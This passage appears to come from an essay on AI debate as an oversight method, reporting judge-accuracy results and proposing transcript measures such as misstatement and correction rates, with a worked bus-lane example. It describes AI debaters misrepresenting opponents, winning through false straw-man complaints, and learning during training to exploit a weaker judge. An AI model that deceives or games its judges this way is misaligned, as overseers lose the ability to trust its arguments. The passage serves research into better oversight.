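| People, COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63% | 70% |
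| People, COVID-19 claims | Consultancy | 61% | 60% |
| People, science and technology | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, science and technology | Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, science and technology | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | Debate | 85% | 79% |

The gain from 41% to 58% is large, but 42% of judges were still wrong after the debate on a question with only two answers. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 51% to 58%. They describe this as the benefit carrying over, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. People did best when several judged the same debate and the researchers combined their votes using weights, which raised accuracy from 46% to 65%.

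The model judges had mixed results, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 may be due to chance. When panels of similar model judges discussed the debate, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. If incorrect positions can be more persuasive in these discussions, we can't assume that a judge will believe an accurate correction.

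Elasky and colleagues asked whether a weaker model's verdicts could serve as rewards for training a stronger one. In the three pairings where a critic helped, debate beat consultancy by about 14 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, though one of these gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In these pairings, the critic was also better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

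All these experiments score the judge's final answer, which doesn't show whether the debaters answered each other's best arguments. Suppose judges pick the right side in 70 of 100 debates, but in 20 of those 70 the winner refuted something the opponent never said. Accuracy is still 70%, the same as if every winner had argued fairly. This kind of scoring also doesn't work for questions that have no right answer, such as the value of a bus lane.

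### What to count in a transcript

Most of the missing information is in the transcript. Elasky and colleagues already reviewed transcripts to see how often judges checked the critic's claims, and a tester could also review them to assess the debaters, using four measures. These measures are proposals, and none of the experiments above reports them.

| Measure | Count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Misstatement rate | Claims that a debater wrongly attributes to the opponent | All claims that debaters attribute to their opponents |
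| Correction rate | Misstatements that the opponent corrects | Misstatements after which the opponent had another turn |
| Uptake | Corrected misstatements that play no part in the verdict | All corrected misstatements |
| Unanswered main reasons | Main reasons that the other side neither disputes nor concedes | Main reasons that the other side had a turn to answer |

Graders can mark each attributed claim as stated, implied or absent, as they do for critiques, but the text they compare the claims with grows during the debate. Once the debater defending the lane concedes that the pharmacy would lose some customers, the opponent can fairly attribute that view to it, even though the written proposal doesn't mention the pharmacy.

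In the Mill Street debate, the debater for the parking attributed two claims to its opponent, that cars would be banned and that the street would be quieter. The opponent had made only the second claim, so the misstatement rate is one in two. The debater for the lane corrected the claim about the ban at the next opportunity, so the correction rate is one in one. The verdict reflects the correction if the councillor explains the vote by saying that nurses need to park, but not if the explanation mentions keeping cars on the street. The gain in speed counts as an unanswered main reason, but the problem with parking near patients' doors doesn't, because the debater for the parking raised it in the last turn.

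A tester can use the counts from many debates to find where corrections fail. Suppose 200 debates contain 80 misstatements. Twenty occur in the last turn, where nobody can reply. Opponents correct 36 of the other 60, and judges follow 27 of those corrections. Debate has visibly corrected 27 of the 80 misstatements, or about a third. The largest group of failures is the 24 misstatements that opponents could have corrected but didn't, so the tester should try to improve the debaters before the judges.

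Judges' explanations are only a rough guide to what influenced them, so uptake needs an experiment as well. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge's opinion after different statements to see whether it settles down, and a tester could ask just before and after a correction. But asking repeatedly may change how people read. It is cleaner to show different versions of the same debate to separate groups. Say that 60% of judges back the lane when nobody mentions a car ban, 40% when the parking's debater brings it up and nobody objects, and 55% when the lane's debater corrects it. The correction has recovered

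(55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 75%

of the support that the misstatement cost. With 100 people in each group, the gap between 40% and 55% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the experiment needs several hundred people per group to be useful.

Another group of judges should read a debate with a *false* correction. The debater for parking accurately says that the proposal promises a quieter street, and the debater for the lane denies it. If the denial persuades nearly as many judges as the honest correction did, the judges are responding to the complaint without checking the text. Debaters could then win by claiming that any damaging objection is a straw man.

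Counting unanswered main reasons is a fair measure only if the debaters know they have to answer them. The original rule doesn't require this, so the tester has to make each side dispute or concede the other's main reason before raising other points. This makes debates longer and gives up some of the simplicity that Irving and colleagues wanted, but a councillor would hear how the debater for parking responds on speed.

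If companies train debaters this way, testers should repeat the misstatement counts during training. If the self-correction argument is right, misstatements should become rarer as debaters learn that making them loses debates. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. If the misstatement rate rises while judge accuracy stays the same, the debaters have probably learned that their misstatements go unchecked.
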